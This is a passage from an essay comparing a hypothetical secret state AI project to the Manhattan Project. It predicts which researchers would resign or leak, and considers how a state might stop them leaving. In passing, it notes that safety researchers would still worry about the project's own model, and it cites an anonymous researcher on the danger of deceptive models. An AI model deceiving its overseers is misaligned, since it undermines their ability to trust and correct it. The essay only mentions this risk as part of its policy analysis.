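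Compartmentalisation makes the second reaction more likely, because people in a secret project are used to hearing nothing. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, AI researchers would also lose their own way of checking on the rival, and each side might then take the other's silence as a sign of a race. Ken Alibek did not fully stop believing in a rival American weapons programme until he had walked through its abandoned plants.

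### Who would leave or speak out

The predictions in the table are inferences from the motives, and nobody has tested them.

| Event | Most likely to leave | Most likely to speak out |
|---|---|---|
| Credible news that the rival is not racing | Those who stayed out of fear and believe the news | Those who believe it but can't afford to leave |
| Technical success | Those who stayed for the problem or want public credit | Those who had put off thinking about how the system would be used |
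| The work turns routine | Those who stayed for the problem | Hardly anyone |
| A respected colleague leaves | Close friends | People with the same doubts, if they learn the colleague's reason |

Senior and well-connected people would hear news about the rival first, so they would be the first to leave, though they might not be the most afraid. Others would stay because they had found a new danger. In an AI project, unlike at Los Alamos, that danger could be the project's own model, which would still worry safety researchers like Samuel Marks after a foreign rival had given up.

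If AI researchers put off the debate until the system works, as Rotblat's curious colleagues did with the bomb, a burst of protest could follow, but it would come when they have the least influence over the system. They may also put the debate off indefinitely. The Trinity test settled whether the bomb would work, but researchers usually learn from a successful AI model how to build a better one. Fascination could therefore keep AI researchers at work for longer than it kept the division leaders at Los Alamos.

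Researchers who leave out of boredom have no grievance to publicise, so outsiders would hardly notice. Compartmentalisation should make them leave sooner, because a small piece of a problem becomes dull faster than the whole. Automating the research may have the same effect.

A departure probably leads to others more often when colleagues know the reason for it. Rotblat's friends heard only his cover story, and nobody is known to have followed him. All of OpenAI's staff knew at once when the board dismissed Sam Altman, and most of them threatened to follow him. The two cases differ in many other ways, including money. Still, a secret project could probably keep most resignations from prompting others by giving each departing researcher a cover story.

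If it is very hard to leave, unhappy staff are more likely to talk anonymously than to resign. This may already be happening to some extent. Several employees of frontier AI companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were, and the researcher she quoted on the danger of deceptive models was anonymous. A secret project with few resignations could still have many unhappy staff, and the absence of leaks would be little evidence against this if staff expected to go to prison for leaking.

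### Whether they could simply leave

One might object that AI researchers are much freer than physicists were in 1944. They face no military draft, and rival companies compete to hire them. Many also have far more savings than wartime physicists had. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so some of its staff may soon not need a salary. Money does not hold everyone, either. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company in September, has since pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. On this view, a secret project that lost its purpose would lose its researchers far more quickly than Los Alamos did.

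The objection is right about the companies as they are now, but a state could remove many of these options. If it brought every leading American laboratory into one project, researchers who quit would have no domestic competitor to join. They could not continue the work alone either, because frontier AI needs data centres that only a few organisations own. In this it is like the bomb, which became the symbol of "big science", Goldberg's (1995) term for research on a scale that no individual could afford. Foreign researchers whose visas depended on the job might also have to leave the country.

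Working abroad would be riskier still. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that in November the Justice Department announced a task force to keep foreign actors from compromising or misusing American AI technology. Its stated purpose does not include stopping people from changing jobs. But before the OpenAI engineer was arrested in October, a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Although the charge against him concerns the recorder and not the recruitment, the case might make other researchers hesitate to talk to a foreign employer.

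A state would find it harder to stop people from quitting AI research altogether. Americans with security clearances can normally resign, though they must still keep the secrets they learned. Without much harsher laws, the government can't take the savings of people who are already rich. It also can't order an unwilling researcher to have good ideas, just as the Soviet Union couldn't order Andrei Sakharov to.

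Making it hard to leave might also put people off joining. Norris, in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert S. Norris’s Interview (2002)*, argues that the Manhattan Project would be difficult to replicate today. Researchers who knew they could not easily leave would have good reason to refuse at the start, while they still had other offers. Those with the most savings and the best reputations could refuse most easily, so the project would begin with fewer of the people best able to resign from it.
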